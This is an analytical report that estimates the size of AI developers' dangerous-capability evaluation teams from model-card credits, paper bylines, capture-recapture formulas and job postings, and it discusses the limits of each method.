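Part-time helpers inflate a contributor list, because someone who helped for a week can get the same credit as someone who worked on the project full-time for a year. Executives inflate some lists as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the 124 contributors listed in the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

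Lists credit people for past work on a model, so they can include people who left before publication. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced in May 2024 that he was leaving the company. He is still listed among the additional leaders in the GPT-4o card, published that August, and among the foundational contributors to o1, because he had worked on both models.

Contributor lists can also undercount evaluation staff. OpenAI does not claim that its o1 list is complete, since it thanks every employee not named on the page. People who build evaluations for a future model, or study a threat without testing a particular release, might not be credited. The lists also omit people who are between projects, as the later credits of o1's 17 evaluators show.

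| Credits | Date | Arrangement | How many of the 17 appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "System Card Contributions" | August 2024 | By function | 12 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | By function | 13 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Alphabetical | 12 |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Alphabetical | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Alphabetical | 12 |

The number fell to four and recovered two days later, so it is very unlikely to reflect changes in staff. Eight of the evaluators missing from the gpt-oss list are on the GPT-5 list. OpenAI had credited different people for two projects finished in the same week. Someone who had only the gpt-oss card might conclude that three-quarters of the 2024 evaluators had left.

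They had also contributed to the gpt-oss tests without credit. The OpenAI card reports results on PaperBench, which measures whether a model can reproduce published AI research from scratch. PaperBench has 13 authors, including Patwardhan and three of o1's 17 evaluators. Only two of the 13 are on the gpt-oss list, and neither is one of those four. Once a test exists, a few people can run it on a new model, so the credits for a release can leave out the people who did most of the work behind its results.

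Smaller gaps on the other lists are just as hard to interpret. Leaving gpt-oss aside, three of the 17 were missing from one list in 2025 and back on a later one. Fifteen of the 17 appear at least once in the four sets of credits from that year. The other two may have left OpenAI, changed jobs within it or worked on something that these lists do not cover. A person's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence of a departure, and even absence from all four does not prove one. (With enough lists, their overlaps can help to estimate how many people are missing from all of them.)

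The credits for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, somewhat support the o1 count. In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) listed 13 people under "Frontier Evals & Preparedness". Twelve were among the 17 listed for o1, and the thirteenth was Patwardhan. If the o1 page had missed a large part of the evaluation team, one or two unfamiliar names would probably have appeared here. This check is weak because o3-mini came soon after o1, and OpenAI may have assigned the same people to both while others worked on something else. The o3-mini list also ends by crediting everyone who contributed to o1, so the drop from 17 to 13 does not show that the team shrank.

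The same post lists 16 people in a separate group called "Eval". One was a preparedness evaluator on o1, another had worked on external red-teaming, and six were credited for o1's reasoning research. OpenAI does not define the group, but its members probably measured how good the model was at mathematics, coding and other ordinary uses. Searching for "eval" and adding the two groups together would give a misleading total of 29 evaluators, more than twice the 13 under the preparedness heading.

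### How the credits changed

OpenAI's credits became less informative about evaluation staff during 2025. The o3-mini launch post in January grouped people by function. For the o3 and o4-mini launch in April, OpenAI (2025) used a single alphabetical list of several hundred people, one of whom appears twice. The gpt-oss and GPT-5 lists in August were also alphabetical.

Contributors are sometimes named outside the system card. The web pages for OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card* list only "OpenAI" as the author, but the o3-mini launch post named people and their functions. A search limited to system cards would therefore miss one of the two most useful lists, and a card without names does not prove that the company credited nobody.

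An older grouped list can help interpret an alphabetical one. Of the 70 people with safety credits on the o1 page in 2024, 18 are among the 124 names in the gpt-oss card, including the four evaluators. The other 106 could be engineers, lawyers, executives or evaluators who joined after o1, and there is no way to tell from the list. The method also assumes that people still do the same work, so a preparedness evaluator who moved to reasoning research in early 2025 would still count as an evaluator. Both problems get worse as the grouped list ages, because more evaluators will have joined and more of the original ones will have changed jobs.

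By September 2026 there were fewer names to compare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra ends with a list of references rather than a contributor list. For papers with long author lists, the references name only the first six authors, whereas the o1 card named every author of the GPT-4 report. This removes a minor source of names, which had linked one of the five apparent newcomers on o1 to earlier work at OpenAI.

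The o3-mini credits, from January 2025, are the latest of these OpenAI credits to identify evaluators as a group. They came out about a year and a half before the disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team, and before OpenAI had rated any model "Critical" for cyber capability. Since then, the company could have doubled its evaluation staff or spread the same people across other teams, and an alphabetical list would not show either change.

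## Author lists of evaluation papers

OpenAI's recent credits no longer show who tested its models, but papers about the tests still list their authors. An author list links people to a particular evaluation and usually gives their employer, which makes it useful for checking contributor lists. But developers publish only some of their evaluation work, and an author may be a contractor, a student or an executive.

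### Counting authors

A count takes five steps:

1. Choose the papers by subject, before looking at the names. A paper qualifies if it introduces a dangerous capability evaluation or reports the results of one. Starting from known evaluators and collecting their papers would mostly find the same people again.
2. Keep the authors who give the developer as their affiliation, and record contractors, interns, fellows and outside co-authors separately.
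3. Match names across the papers, allowing for nicknames, initials and misspellings.
4. Fix a time window. A window of a few months misses people who are between papers, while one of several years combines people who never worked at the company at the same time.
5. Count the distinct authors, then count how many of them appear more than once.

The count of distinct authors includes people who helped with only one paper. Recurring authors are more likely to work mainly on evaluations, but they may not be employees.

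### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two of the tests in OpenAI's system cards have their own papers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 competitions from the website Kaggle, and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests them on reproducing 20 research papers. The table compares the papers' authors with the people on OpenAI's o1 contributions page.

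| Authors | MLE-bench | PaperBench | Either paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among o1's 17 preparedness evaluators | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Elsewhere on the o1 page | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Not on the o1 page | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 17 |

The papers have 17 distinct authors in total, and the o1 page lists 17 preparedness evaluators, but only five people are in both groups. The matching totals are a coincidence and do not corroborate either record.

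Eight people wrote both papers, but five of them are missing from the o1 page, so it would be risky to treat recurring authors as the core of OpenAI's staff. The 12 evaluators who wrote neither paper may have been just as active, since both papers cover AI research and the team also tested for biological and cyber risks.

Matching the names took some care. Mia Glaese, whom the o1 page lists under safety leadership, appears as Amelia Glaese in PaperBench. MLE-bench gives its first author's family name first, so a program that takes the last word as the surname would get it wrong. PaperBench's citation of MLE-bench lists only 10 of its 12 authors, which is a reason to take names from the paper itself.

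In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash model on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. All eight authors list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, so all eight count as in-house, but one paper isn't enough to tell which of them work regularly on evaluations.

The eight authors also relied on other people's work. Pattern Labs, an outside firm, provided the challenges. Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued the cases of attempted AI misuse, about 12,000 in all, that the authors used to choose which kinds of attack to study, and experts estimated how costly each stage of an attack would be.

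### Anthropic's bylines

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team publishes much of its work as blog posts, which have bylines like those of papers. Five posts from December 2025 to May 2026 concern computer security:

- Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.
- Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in software at scale.
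- Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, described how the same model found 22 flaws in two weeks.
- Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, examined the model that came next.
- Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, ran Mythos Preview on three sets of tests.

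| Post | Date | Names | Also on the April 2026 byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | December 2025 | 6 | 2 |
| Carlini and colleagues | February 2026 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben Asher and colleagues | March 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| Carlini and colleagues | April 2026 | 26 | 26 |
| Cheng and colleagues | May 2026 | 5 | 5 |

The four posts from 2026 list 43 author names, which belong to 26 people. Ten of them appear on more than one post, and three appear on all four. Including the December post raises the number of people to 30 and leaves the number of recurring authors at ten.

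The Firefox post is a borderline case because it describes both a collaboration to fix a browser and a demonstration of what the model can do. Leaving it out would not change the number of distinct authors, but would lower the number of recurring authors from ten to nine.

The April post lists 26 people, whereas Graham had put the whole Frontier Red Team at 15 researchers a few months earlier. The team may have grown quickly, but more likely some of the 26 worked elsewhere in the company. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview to secure critical software, on the same day as the post, and that probably needed people from several teams. The byline is split into a block of seven names and a block of 19, which suggests that the seven did more of the work described in the post.

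The byline isn't an upper limit on the team's size either. All five posts are about computer security, so someone who works only on biological risks had little reason to appear. Around ten is a reasonable minimum for the number of people who worked repeatedly on Anthropic's published security research in this period, but it is not an estimate of the company's evaluation staff.

### Contractors, fellows and outside authors

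An affiliation on a paper does not always indicate employment. MLE-bench lists all 12 of its authors under "OpenAI", but two of them say on their web pages that they were contractors for the Preparedness team. One of the two also reports contributing to the o1 system card, yet neither is on the o1 contributions page. OpenAI therefore seems to have left at least some contractors out of the o1 credits while including them in its papers.

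The clue about a third author, who is missing from the o1 page, is weaker. This author's contact address in PaperBench ends in "c-openai.com" instead of "openai.com". In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Is @c-openai.com an official openai email domain?*, a user asked about an invitation from that domain to write questions that ChatGPT could not answer. One reply called the domain and the project legitimate. The "c" may stand for "contractor", but nobody in the thread says who gets such addresses.

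Five MLE-bench authors are missing from the o1 page, and two of them are known contractors, so the best estimate for OpenAI in 2024 could rise from 18 to 21 at most. The other three wrote both papers with those two and may well have had similar contracts, so 18 remains the better estimate.

Fellows and interns need a separate category because some later join the staff. In their December post, Xiao and colleagues mark two of their six authors as members of the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. One of the two is also on the April and May 2026 bylines, and may have joined Anthropic's staff by then or may still have been a fellow. A start date from another record would show which. Until one is found, the in-house total for the December post is four, or five if that person had already joined.

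Some authors are former employees. Chan and colleagues mark two as having done their work "while at OpenAI", which implies that both had left by the time the paper came out. These two belong in a count of everyone employed during 2024 but not in a count of staff on 31 December.

Outside co-authors are easy to exclude when a paper gives their university or firm. Blog posts make this harder because they describe outside work without listing the people who did it in the byline. Two of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used came from outside groups. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd built ExploitBench. Four academic institutions developed ExploitGym, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those contributors may have done evaluation work that appears only in the academics' paper, so a search of the developers' own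 websites would miss it.

The boundary between authorship and acknowledgement can be arbitrary. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues thank 40 people, including 22 authors of the papers the agents had to reproduce, who checked the scoring schemes, and eight machine learning PhDs and PhD students, who attempted the tasks for comparison. They thank another eight for advice and collaboration, one of whom has the same name as an o1 evaluator who co-wrote MLE-bench. Counting acknowledged people as well as authors would raise PaperBench's overlap with the 17 evaluators from three to four.

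### Fractional credit

Counting every author equally makes a paper with 26 authors look much more important than one with five. Fractional credit corrects this by giving each of a paper's n authors 1/n of the paper, then adding up each person's shares:

credit = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + …

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of authors on the papers that the person helped write. Someone who helped write only MLE-bench gets 1/12, or 0.083. Someone who helped write both OpenAI papers gets 1/12 + 1/13 = 0.16. The o1 evaluators on the two papers have a combined credit of 4/12 + 3/13 = 0.56, or 28% of the total credit for the two papers.

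The method can produce large differences between colleagues. The three people on all four of Anthropic's 2026 posts get 0.58 each, while the sixteen who appear only on the April byline get 0.04 each, though some of them may have spent just as long on evaluations.

Fractional credit measures output because the shares always add up to the number of papers. Two papers have a total credit of two whether 10 people wrote them or 100. If a company doubled its evaluation team and published the same number of papers, the total would stay the same and the average credit per person would halve. An evaluator who spent the year on unpublished tests would get no credit.

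It does not measure effort either. According to Starace and colleagues, building the scoring schemes was the most time-consuming part of PaperBench, and each one took an expert several full days. If "several" means five, the 20 schemes took 100 working days, or about 0.44 FTE for a year. If all the other work took four times as long, the whole project took about 2.2 FTE for a year, compared with 13 listed authors and a total credit of one.

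### Two studies of published safety research

Two studies have measured how much safety research developers publish. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and they searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the category that fit it best.

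Nine papers, or 11%, were about safety evaluations. Another 31 were about improving human feedback, which developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpretability. The evaluation category covers tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm as well as tests for dangerous capabilities.

If each of the nine papers had 12 authors, as MLE-bench does, the number of distinct authors could be anywhere from 12, if the same group wrote them all, to 108, if nobody wrote more than one. The first-author rule is another problem because it counts a paper with one author at a developer and ten at universities if the developer's employee is listed first. It excludes a paper with ten authors at the developer if a university researcher is listed first, unless the company put the paper on its website.

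Applying the 11% to a count of safety staff requires assuming that every paper takes the same amount of work and that evaluators publish as often as other safety researchers. On those assumptions, Olson's 373 people at four developers would include about 42 evaluators. Evaluators probably publish fewer papers, since much of their work goes into system cards, and Delaney and colleagues left out research that companies shared in other forms. They also note that companies may keep some safety research private for commercial or national security reasons, or to avoid the trouble of writing a paper.

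The other study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers a longer period with less human checking. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The author then used the language model Gemini-Flash-3 to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety work changed over time.

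The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Anthropic may not have done less safety research, because the share would also fall if the company published more about its products. The author acknowledges this and warns that a post on a company's front page is not the same as an entry in an index of papers.

Classifying work by title also loses information. Anthropic lists "Project Vend", about an AI running a small shop, and "Project Fetch", about people using Claude to operate a robot dog, among the Frontier Red Team's articles. Neither a person nor a model could tell from these titles whether the work concerned safety. Rounding can add to the error. If the model gave a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% of capabilities and 25% of something else, the work would count as non-safety even though safety was the most likely category.

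Post counts are an unreliable guide to team size, even if every post is classified correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed 38 posts by the Frontier Red Team and 35 by the Interpretability team. The two teams could differ greatly in size, since a post may describe two weeks of testing or a year of research.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Some evaluators will be missing from both a contributor list and an author list. Their number can be estimated if the lists overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make another catch. If a fifth of the new catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population.

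For staff, one list has n₁ people, the other has n₂, and m people are on both. If the lists are independent and everyone has an equal chance of appearing, the overlap as a share of n₂ should be close to n₁ as a share of the whole group, N. So m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With a small overlap this tends to be too high, and with no overlap it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's correction reduces the problem by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

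N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The o1 page and MLE-bench are a suitable pair to compare because OpenAI published both in late 2024. The o1 page lists 17 preparedness evaluators, and MLE-bench lists 12 authors. The result below comes from checking each MLE-bench author against the o1 page.

| MLE-bench authors | Number |
|---|---|
| Preparedness evaluators on the o1 page | 4 |
| Tejal Patwardhan, an o1 safety lead | 1 |
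| Under "Safety Leadership" on the o1 page | 2 |
| Contractors by their own account | 2 |
| Others not on the o1 page | 3 |
| Total | 12 |

Removing the two known contractors leaves ten authors who may have been employees. With n₁ = 17, n₂ = 10 and m = 4, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 17 × 10 / 4 = 42.5. Chapman's correction gives 18 × 11 / 5 − 1 = 38.6. Together the two lists contain 23 people, so the corrected estimate implies that about 16 more were on neither list.

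A single match makes a large difference:

| People on both lists | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 42.5 | 38.6 |
| 5 | 34.0 | 32.0 |

One of the four matched names is fairly common. If it belonged to two different people, the corrected estimate would rise by ten. Finding one more match would lower the estimate by about seven.

Chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. The usual formula for the standard error of Chapman's estimate is

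√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

which comes to about ten people. A conventional 95% range would run from about 19 to 58. The bottom of that range is impossible if everyone on the lists belongs to the group, since they already name 23 people.

Who belongs on the lists matters just as much. The o1 page lists nobody in two safety groups, so the three leaders among the MLE-bench authors could not also appear under "Preparedness Evaluations". Patwardhan is already in the best estimate of 18, so it makes sense to add her to the 17 and count her as a match. The other two, Lilian Weng and Aleksander Madry, had wider management roles and are better left out.

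| MLE-bench authors included | n₁ | n₂ | m | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 51.0 | 45.8 |
| Without the two known contractors | 17 | 10 | 4 | 42.5 | 38.6 |
| Also without Weng and Madry, and with Patwardhan as a match | 18 | 8 | 5 | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without the three others missing from the o1 page | 18 | 5 | 5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The estimate falls from 46 to 18 with no change in the formula or the documents. The final row matches the 18 evaluators counted from the o1 credits because it excludes every author missing from those credits, which makes the formula return the length of the o1 list. The match is therefore circular and does not confirm the count. Removing the three people fairly would require separate evidence that they were contractors.

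The most defensible estimate is therefore 18 to 28 employees who might have appeared in either record. The lower half of that range is more likely because contractors appear to have done much of the work on MLE-bench.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes a stable group. It can still estimate the group's size on the earlier date if people only leave between the two dates, or on the later date if people only join. If some leave and others join, there are fewer matches and the estimate is too high for either date. Turnover is probably a minor problem for the o1 example because the lists are only a couple of months apart. One of the two MLE-bench authors who had left OpenAI is still among the 17, since the o1 page credits past work.

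Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. Treating one person as two, because of a nickname or a misspelling, removes a match and raises the estimate, while treating two people with the same name as one lowers it.

Unequal chances of being listed usually make the estimate too low, because the same prominent people keep reappearing and the lists seem to cover most of the team. Suppose a team has 40 members. Ten are prominent and have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 30 have a 20% chance. Each list would have about 14 names, eight from the prominent group and six from the rest. The expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 7.6 people, so the estimate is 14 × 14 / 7.6, or about 26.

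Anthropic's bylines show how large this effect might be. The February 2026 post has seven names and the May post has five, with three people on both. Chapman's formula gives 8 × 6 / 4 − 1 = 11 people, but the April post has 26 names. Some of the 26 may have come from other teams, and the short posts may have covered narrower projects, but the estimate is still less than half the number of people who worked on closely related research that spring.

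Only one of the lists has to give everyone an equal chance of appearing, if the lists are otherwise independent. For example, OpenAI's biologists had little reason to work on MLE-bench. That would not distort the result if the o1 page covered biologists and machine learning engineers equally well, because the share of MLE-bench authors on the o1 page would still indicate what share of the whole team the page lists. The result is distorted when both lists favour the same people.

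How a company organises its work can also make lists depend on each other. The same group of people wrote much of MLE-bench and PaperBench, so their author lists overlap heavily. If OpenAI assigned some evaluators to test o1 while others built new benchmarks, the o1 page would share fewer names with the papers than expected by chance. The results in the table include every listed author.

| Pair of lists | People on both | Lincoln–Petersen |
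|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench and PaperBench | 8 | 19.5 |
| o1 evaluators and MLE-bench | 4 | 51.0 |
| o1 evaluators and PaperBench | 3 | 73.7 |

The documents came out within about six months of each other, so hiring probably explains little of the difference between 20 and 74. Dependence between the lists and their mix of contractors and leaders are better explanations.

Even a perfect pair of lists can be used to estimate only the number of people who had some chance of being on one. If 15 members of a 40-person team never sign a paper or receive a credit, two independent lists of the other 25 will give an estimate of 25. Adding more papers by the same authors would make that estimate more precise, but it would still exclude the other 15.

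## Job postings

Credits and author lists leave out evaluators who never publish. Job postings can reveal some of their work and, unlike a list of names, describe the background a company is looking for. However, a posting shows only that a company wanted to hire someone on a certain date, not how many people already do the job.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) also warn that the postings they collected for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, don't reliably show how large a team is or how many people it will hire. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none.

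### From postings to hires

Turning postings into growth takes three further numbers:

growth = P × f × h − D

Here P is the number of postings, f is the share the company fills, h is the average number of hires per filled posting, and D is the number of people who leave over the same period. Companies rarely publish f, h or D.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team allows a rough check because its size is public. The team had 11 people in December 2024. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), published by a team member on 3 February 2025, linked to seven job postings. The table applies low and high assumptions to those postings.

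| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | 7 | 7 |
| Share filled | 50% | 100% |
| Hires per filled posting | 1 | 2 |
| Hires | 3.5 | 14 |
| Departures | 2 | 0 |
| Growth | 1.5 | 14 |
| Resulting team | 12.5 | 25 |

By September the team had about 15 members, much closer to the low result. That doesn't show which assumptions were right, because Anthropic could have hired four people and lost none, or hired seven and lost three. Some of the newcomers may also have answered later postings or moved from other teams. Two of the seven postings were London versions of other postings, so there were only five different jobs.

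One job posting can lead to several hires. The job-listing site Jobera showed 393 open positions at Anthropic on 22 May 2026, with 95 new and 147 closed that month. Anthropic's reported headcounts imply that it added more than 500 people a month between May and September. If postings kept closing at the May rate, Anthropic averaged more than three hires per filled posting, even if it filled every job it took down. The ratio is probably lower for evaluators than for the company as a whole, because a company can use one posting to recruit a whole sales team but may need only one expert on nerve agents.

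Some postings are for jobs that someone has left. OpenAI posted *Head of Preparedness* (2025) on 18 December to fill a job whose previous holder it had reassigned in 2024. It had a new head by February, but an estimate that counts this hire as growth should also count the earlier departure.

Teams can also grow through internal transfers, without advertising. In March 2026 Anthropic was looking for an "Internal Mobility Program Manager", which suggests it expected enough transfers to need someone to manage them. An evaluation team that recruited mainly from inside the company could double in size with few public job postings.

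### A ceiling on evaluation postings

Denain and Hutcheson looked at open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both, and their share had grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Rapid growth in sales hiring can shrink research's share of postings even if the number of research jobs stays the same or rises, so the number of jobs is more useful than the percentage.

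Denain and Hutcheson found 21 roles related to chip development at OpenAI and put them at 3% of the company's listings. That implies 21 / 0.03 = 700 open roles. Research accounted for 7% of these, or 49 roles. Both percentages are rounded, so the number of research roles could be anywhere from 39 to 63.

Anthropic's own careers page, *Join our team*, listed 409 roles on 7 March, and 12% of 409 is also about 49. If every evaluation job counted as research, neither company was advertising more than about 49 of them. The real number was surely far smaller, since research also includes pre-training, interpretability and other work.

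Evaluation jobs listed outside research could push the total above this upper limit. OpenAI lists a data scientist for Preparedness under "Data Science" and a biosafety red-teaming specialist under "Intelligence & Investigations". Anthropic's March list included a biological safety scientist and a red-team engineer among its safeguards jobs, separately from the main group of research roles. The Frontier Red Team is part of Anthropic's policy organisation, so an analyst could reasonably have classed its vacancies as policy.

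The ceiling of 49 evaluation jobs is fairly safe. The total could exceed it only if evaluation jobs outside research outnumbered research jobs unrelated to evaluation. If five of the 49 research jobs were for evaluators, exceeding the ceiling would require at least 45 evaluation jobs elsewhere in the company, and neither company's job titles suggest anything close to that.

### Counting the vacancies

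Counting job postings directly requires search terms and a rule for which results to include. For Anthropic, the search covers job titles containing "Frontier Red Team" or "eval", which also matches "evals" and "evaluations". For OpenAI, it covers postings that mention "Preparedness" or evaluations. The wide rule includes every result, while the narrow rule includes a job only if the posting describes work on dangerous capabilities and the job is not mainly about safeguards or product quality.

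The OpenAI search found 13 jobs, in three groups:

- Seven pass the narrow rule. Five are research jobs: OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control*. The other two are OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* and OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*.
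- Two are Preparedness jobs that mainly concern safeguards: OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness*.
- Four mention evaluations but mainly involve other work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* are about making models behave safely. The other two are on a list of 817 jobs that OpenAI published in mid-2026. One is for an engineer who works on evaluations for customer-support software, and the other is on a team that trains AI agents.

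| Company and date | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 March 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, 10 April 2026 | 3 | 7 |
| Anthropic, 23 April 2026 | 3 | 7 |
| OpenAI, mostly June to September 2026 | 7 | 13 |

The wide rule gives roughly twice as many jobs as the narrow one at both companies. The rows are not directly comparable, because each Anthropic figure describes a single day, while the OpenAI jobs were open at various times and four have no date. The biosafety job, for example, was not on the list of 817. OpenAI's figures are also minimums, because its job titles often don't mention evaluation.

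Anthropic's wide count stayed at seven between 7 March and 10 April, but the jobs in it changed. The company took down a hardware job on the Frontier Red Team and an "expression of interest" for model evaluations, which invites people to apply without promising a vacancy. It added jobs for a manager of the team that writes and tests prompts for its products and an analyst who enforces its usage rules. The wide count therefore does not reflect the drop in openings for people who test dangerous capabilities.

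There were only four different Frontier Red Team jobs across the three dates, but adding up the vacancies on each date would give ten because three of the jobs were open on all three. Those dates span 47 days, whereas Jobera gives 18 days as the average for an Anthropic listing. Anthropic may have struggled to fill the three jobs or kept them open to hire several people. One of them has a salary range of $320,000 to $850,000, which suggests that Anthropic would at least consider people at different levels of seniority.

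Even the narrow rule requires judgement. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team, Emerging Risks* posting concerns risks to society from advanced models, which may not include the severe harms that dangerous capability evaluations cover. Leaving it out would lower the counts to three in March and two in April. The search also missed the biological safety scientist posting, because its title contains neither search term. Including it would raise each count by one.

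A drop in vacancies can also reflect a change in a team's work. Heaton's seven postings in February 2025 were all for designing or running tests of dangerous capabilities, including two jobs in biosecurity and two for the evaluations required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models. None of the four Frontier Red Team jobs in March 2026 had biology in its title. The job in autonomous systems combined evaluations with building AI agents to defend against hostile ones. The fall from seven to four is weak evidence that Anthropic needed fewer evaluators, because other teams may have taken over some of the testing.

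The job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gives a broader count. In March 2026, its *OpenAI* page listed 30 open roles in safety, policy and security, more than four times the seven that pass the narrow rule. For Anthropic, the board listed 38 at some point between March and November. These figures are closer to a count of vacancies for safety staff, with security and policy jobs added.

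In August 2026, after the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, the company's posting for a mitigations researcher still described the team as active. This weakly supports OpenAI's denial, because recruiters often leave old descriptions in place after a reorganisation.

### Backgrounds the companies asked for

Job requirements show whom a company hoped to attract. Four of Heaton's seven postings for the Frontier Red Team in February 2025 were for research scientists, and three were for research engineers. The scientists would join small groups for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, work out what could make a model dangerous and design tests for it. Heaton called building and running the evaluations the best job in the world for generalist engineers interested in AI. The engineers would build secure test environments, automate the analysis and write software to get the best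 performance out of a model. Specialists inside and outside the company would supply the knowledge of biology or hacking.

A 2026 posting for the same team, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, lists strong software engineering first, then experience building AI agents. Strong candidates "may also have" familiarity with safety research. Applicants should care deeply about AI safety, but that does not require a previous job in the field.

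OpenAI was more flexible about the background it wanted in its head of preparedness. It asked for deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, along with experience of rigorous testing and of leading technical teams or projects. It listed knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity or deceptive models as only "nice to have". An alignment researcher, a security engineer or a capabilities researcher could each have met those requirements. Rogelberg reported the salary as $555,000 plus equity, so this posting is a poor guide to what the company expected of junior evaluators.

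The table separates four kinds of experience. A dash means that the available description of the job does not mention it.

| Job | Machine learning or software | Security | Biology or chemistry | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy) | Expected | — | — | An advantage |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | One accepted field | One accepted field | An advantage | One accepted field |
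| OpenAI, biological and chemical risks researcher | Expected | Red-teaming mindset | — | — |
| OpenAI, biosafety specialist | Enough to work with engineers | — | At least eight years | An advantage |
| OpenAI, threat modeller | Must know how evaluations work | One route to the required experience | — | Must know the alignment literature |
| OpenAI, Preparedness data scientist | Data analysis and coding | Strongly preferred | — | Interest expected |

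A job's subject is a poor guide to the background of the person who fills it, as the two biology jobs at OpenAI show. For the researcher, OpenAI wanted machine learning engineering skills and a habit of looking for ways to misuse a system, so it would probably be wrong to count this as a job for a biologist. For the specialist, OpenAI required at least eight years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and treated experience with AI safety evaluations as a bonus.

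None of the six jobs required previous work on a safety team. Only the threat modeller job clearly required knowledge of safety research, and for that OpenAI asked for a strong grasp of the literature, not a record of contributing to it. This is some evidence that the companies were willing to recruit evaluators from outside the field, and that evaluation staff need not come from alignment research.

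Job postings are not evidence of who got the jobs. If 50 software engineers and five alignment researchers apply, the company may still choose an alignment researcher, because that person needs less training. Anthropic also tells applicants that strong candidates will not always meet every requirement. Its job titles also reveal little about backgrounds. Anthropic says in *Shape how AI meets the world*, its advice to applicants, that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering.

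Capabilities teams want many of the same skills as evaluation teams. In March 2026 Anthropic was also hiring an engineer for reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, which means training a model through trial and error on security tasks. Building those tasks is much like building a hacking test, except that they are used to improve the model rather than measure it. An engineer could move between the two jobs with little retraining, so evaluation teams may compete for staff with capabilities teams as much as with alignment teams.

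### Demand for evaluators

Public research on hiring in AI safety mostly covers broad groups, such as technical researchers and policy staff, and includes little about evaluators. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may complete research fellowships in 2026, but many are at the start of their careers, and employers have trouble finding senior researchers who can work independently and supervise others. A shortage of applicants is therefore unlikely to limit the size of evaluation teams, though a shortage of experienced applicants might.

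The evidence is clearest for security. A recent analysis found that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills. The share would be much lower across all the companies' vacancies, because the board selects for safety, policy and security jobs. The share also combines jobs protecting a company's own systems with jobs testing what a model can attack.

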